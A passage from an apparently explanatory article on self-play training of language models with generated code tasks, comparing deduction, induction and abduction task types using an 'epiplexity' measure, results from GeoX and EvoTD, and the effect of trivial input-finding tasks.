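where both terms are in bits. The size of the best model is the epiplexity, and the surprise that remains is what still looks random to the learner.

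Nobody can search through all possible models, so Liu and colleagues train one and add up how far its surprise at each token z falls:

epiplexity ≈ Σ [log₂(1/P_before(z)) − log₂(1/P_after(z))]

A token whose surprise falls from 3 bits to 1 contributes 2 bits, while a fair coin toss contributes nothing unless the model memorises it. To guard against memorisation, Liu and colleagues stop at the point where the sum of the estimated model size per token and the error on unseen data is lowest.

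Induction data had much higher epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure, than abduction or deduction data. Induction also made the largest difference in Zhao and colleagues' ablation. Stronger proposers produced data with more learnable structure. As solvers got larger, they found more structure up to a point and then less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to memorisation. Epiplexity fluctuated sharply during self-play, which suggests that continued training didn't reliably produce richer tasks.

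The estimate is a sum over tokens, so some of induction's lead could come from length alone unless the datasets had the same number of tokens. An induction example includes several input-output pairs and a whole program as its answer, while the answer to an abduction task may be a single number.

Trivial tasks could also lower the figure for abduction. If the training data include constant programs paired with the proposer's inputs, a model can learn from those examples only which inputs proposers tend to choose.

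Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as small and diagnostic. They note that the measure is recent and not yet widely validated, and that learnable structure isn't necessarily useful for solving tasks. The measure therefore can't replace measurements of accuracy.

### Abduction outside ordinary code

The clearest result in favour of abduction comes from *GeoX* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which adapted AZR's loop to a model that writes and answers questions about satellite images. A program might count the ships of a given type. In deduction, the solver gets the type "cargo" and must give the count. In abduction, it gets the count 7 and must name a type that produces it.

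Ahn and colleagues trained some versions of their system on only one task type and others with one type removed. Deduction was the best single type, but removing abduction from the full mixture did the most harm. This suggests that a task type can be weak alone and still useful in combination, which Zhao and colleagues' ablation couldn't show. But with either of its two base models, the full system gained only 1.2 points on the benchmark used for this comparison, so the ranking probably depends on small differences.

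GeoX has trivial preimages too. Its seed program takes a phrase and returns True if the image contains a matching object. If the target is False, "giraffe" is a correct answer for almost any satellite image, so the solver needn't look at the image. If the ranking is right, abduction can help even when the format allows such tasks, though Ahn and colleagues don't report how common these tasks were.

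Results on logic problems are less favourable. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* tested whether training helped on kinds of problem missing from the training data. For deduction, induction and analogy, gains on the missing kinds were about 50% to 70% of the gains on the included kinds. For abduction, performance fell. In six of the ten training mixtures tested, the model did significantly worse on the missing kinds than before this training.

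*Beyond 'Aha!'* (2025) trained separate models on deduction, induction and abduction puzzles and found that they made complementary errors. Merging the models' weights raised average accuracy in mathematics, coding and science by 2% at 7 billion parameters and 4% at 32 billion, compared with instruction-tuned models. The merged result doesn't show how much abduction contributed, and the puzzles weren't input-finding tasks in code.

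### What trivial tasks might teach

Early in training, even constant programs can help a model learn to write its answers in the required format. This skill transfers to any benchmark that extracts answers automatically, but once the model has it, there is little more to learn from constant programs.

After that, the effect depends on the training algorithm. AZR compares rewards across many tasks, so it can reinforce a correct answer to a constant program. EvoTD, which filters out tasks that the solver always or never gets right, samples sixteen answers per task and compares them. If all sixteen are correct, it skips the task. If the solver makes a mistake one time in ten, at least one of the sixteen answers will be wrong 81% of the time, and the solver then learns to avoid the mistake.

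EvoTD's results show that the choice of tasks matters. Ye and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 6,000 generated tasks, and its average on five coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.1 to 45.2. Training on the same number of tasks from Evol-Instruct, which prompts a model to rewrite existing tasks into harder or more varied ones, raised the average only to 41.2. EvoTD also raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, from 64.0 to 67.1. But the ablations removed methods of creating tasks, not task types, so they don't show whether abduction helped or trivial tasks did harm.

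For code, no published experiment seems to compare filtered with unfiltered input-finding tasks while keeping everything else the same. Haluptzok and colleagues trained only on generated puzzles, which are input-finding tasks, but filtered out trivial ones first. A direct test would need three versions of AZR: one with all its abduction tasks, one with the trivial ones replaced, and one with no abduction tasks. Detecting an effect of 1.3 points in mathematics would take eleven runs of each version, or about 2,300 GPU-hours in total at the 71 GPU-hours per run that *CompassPlay* reports.
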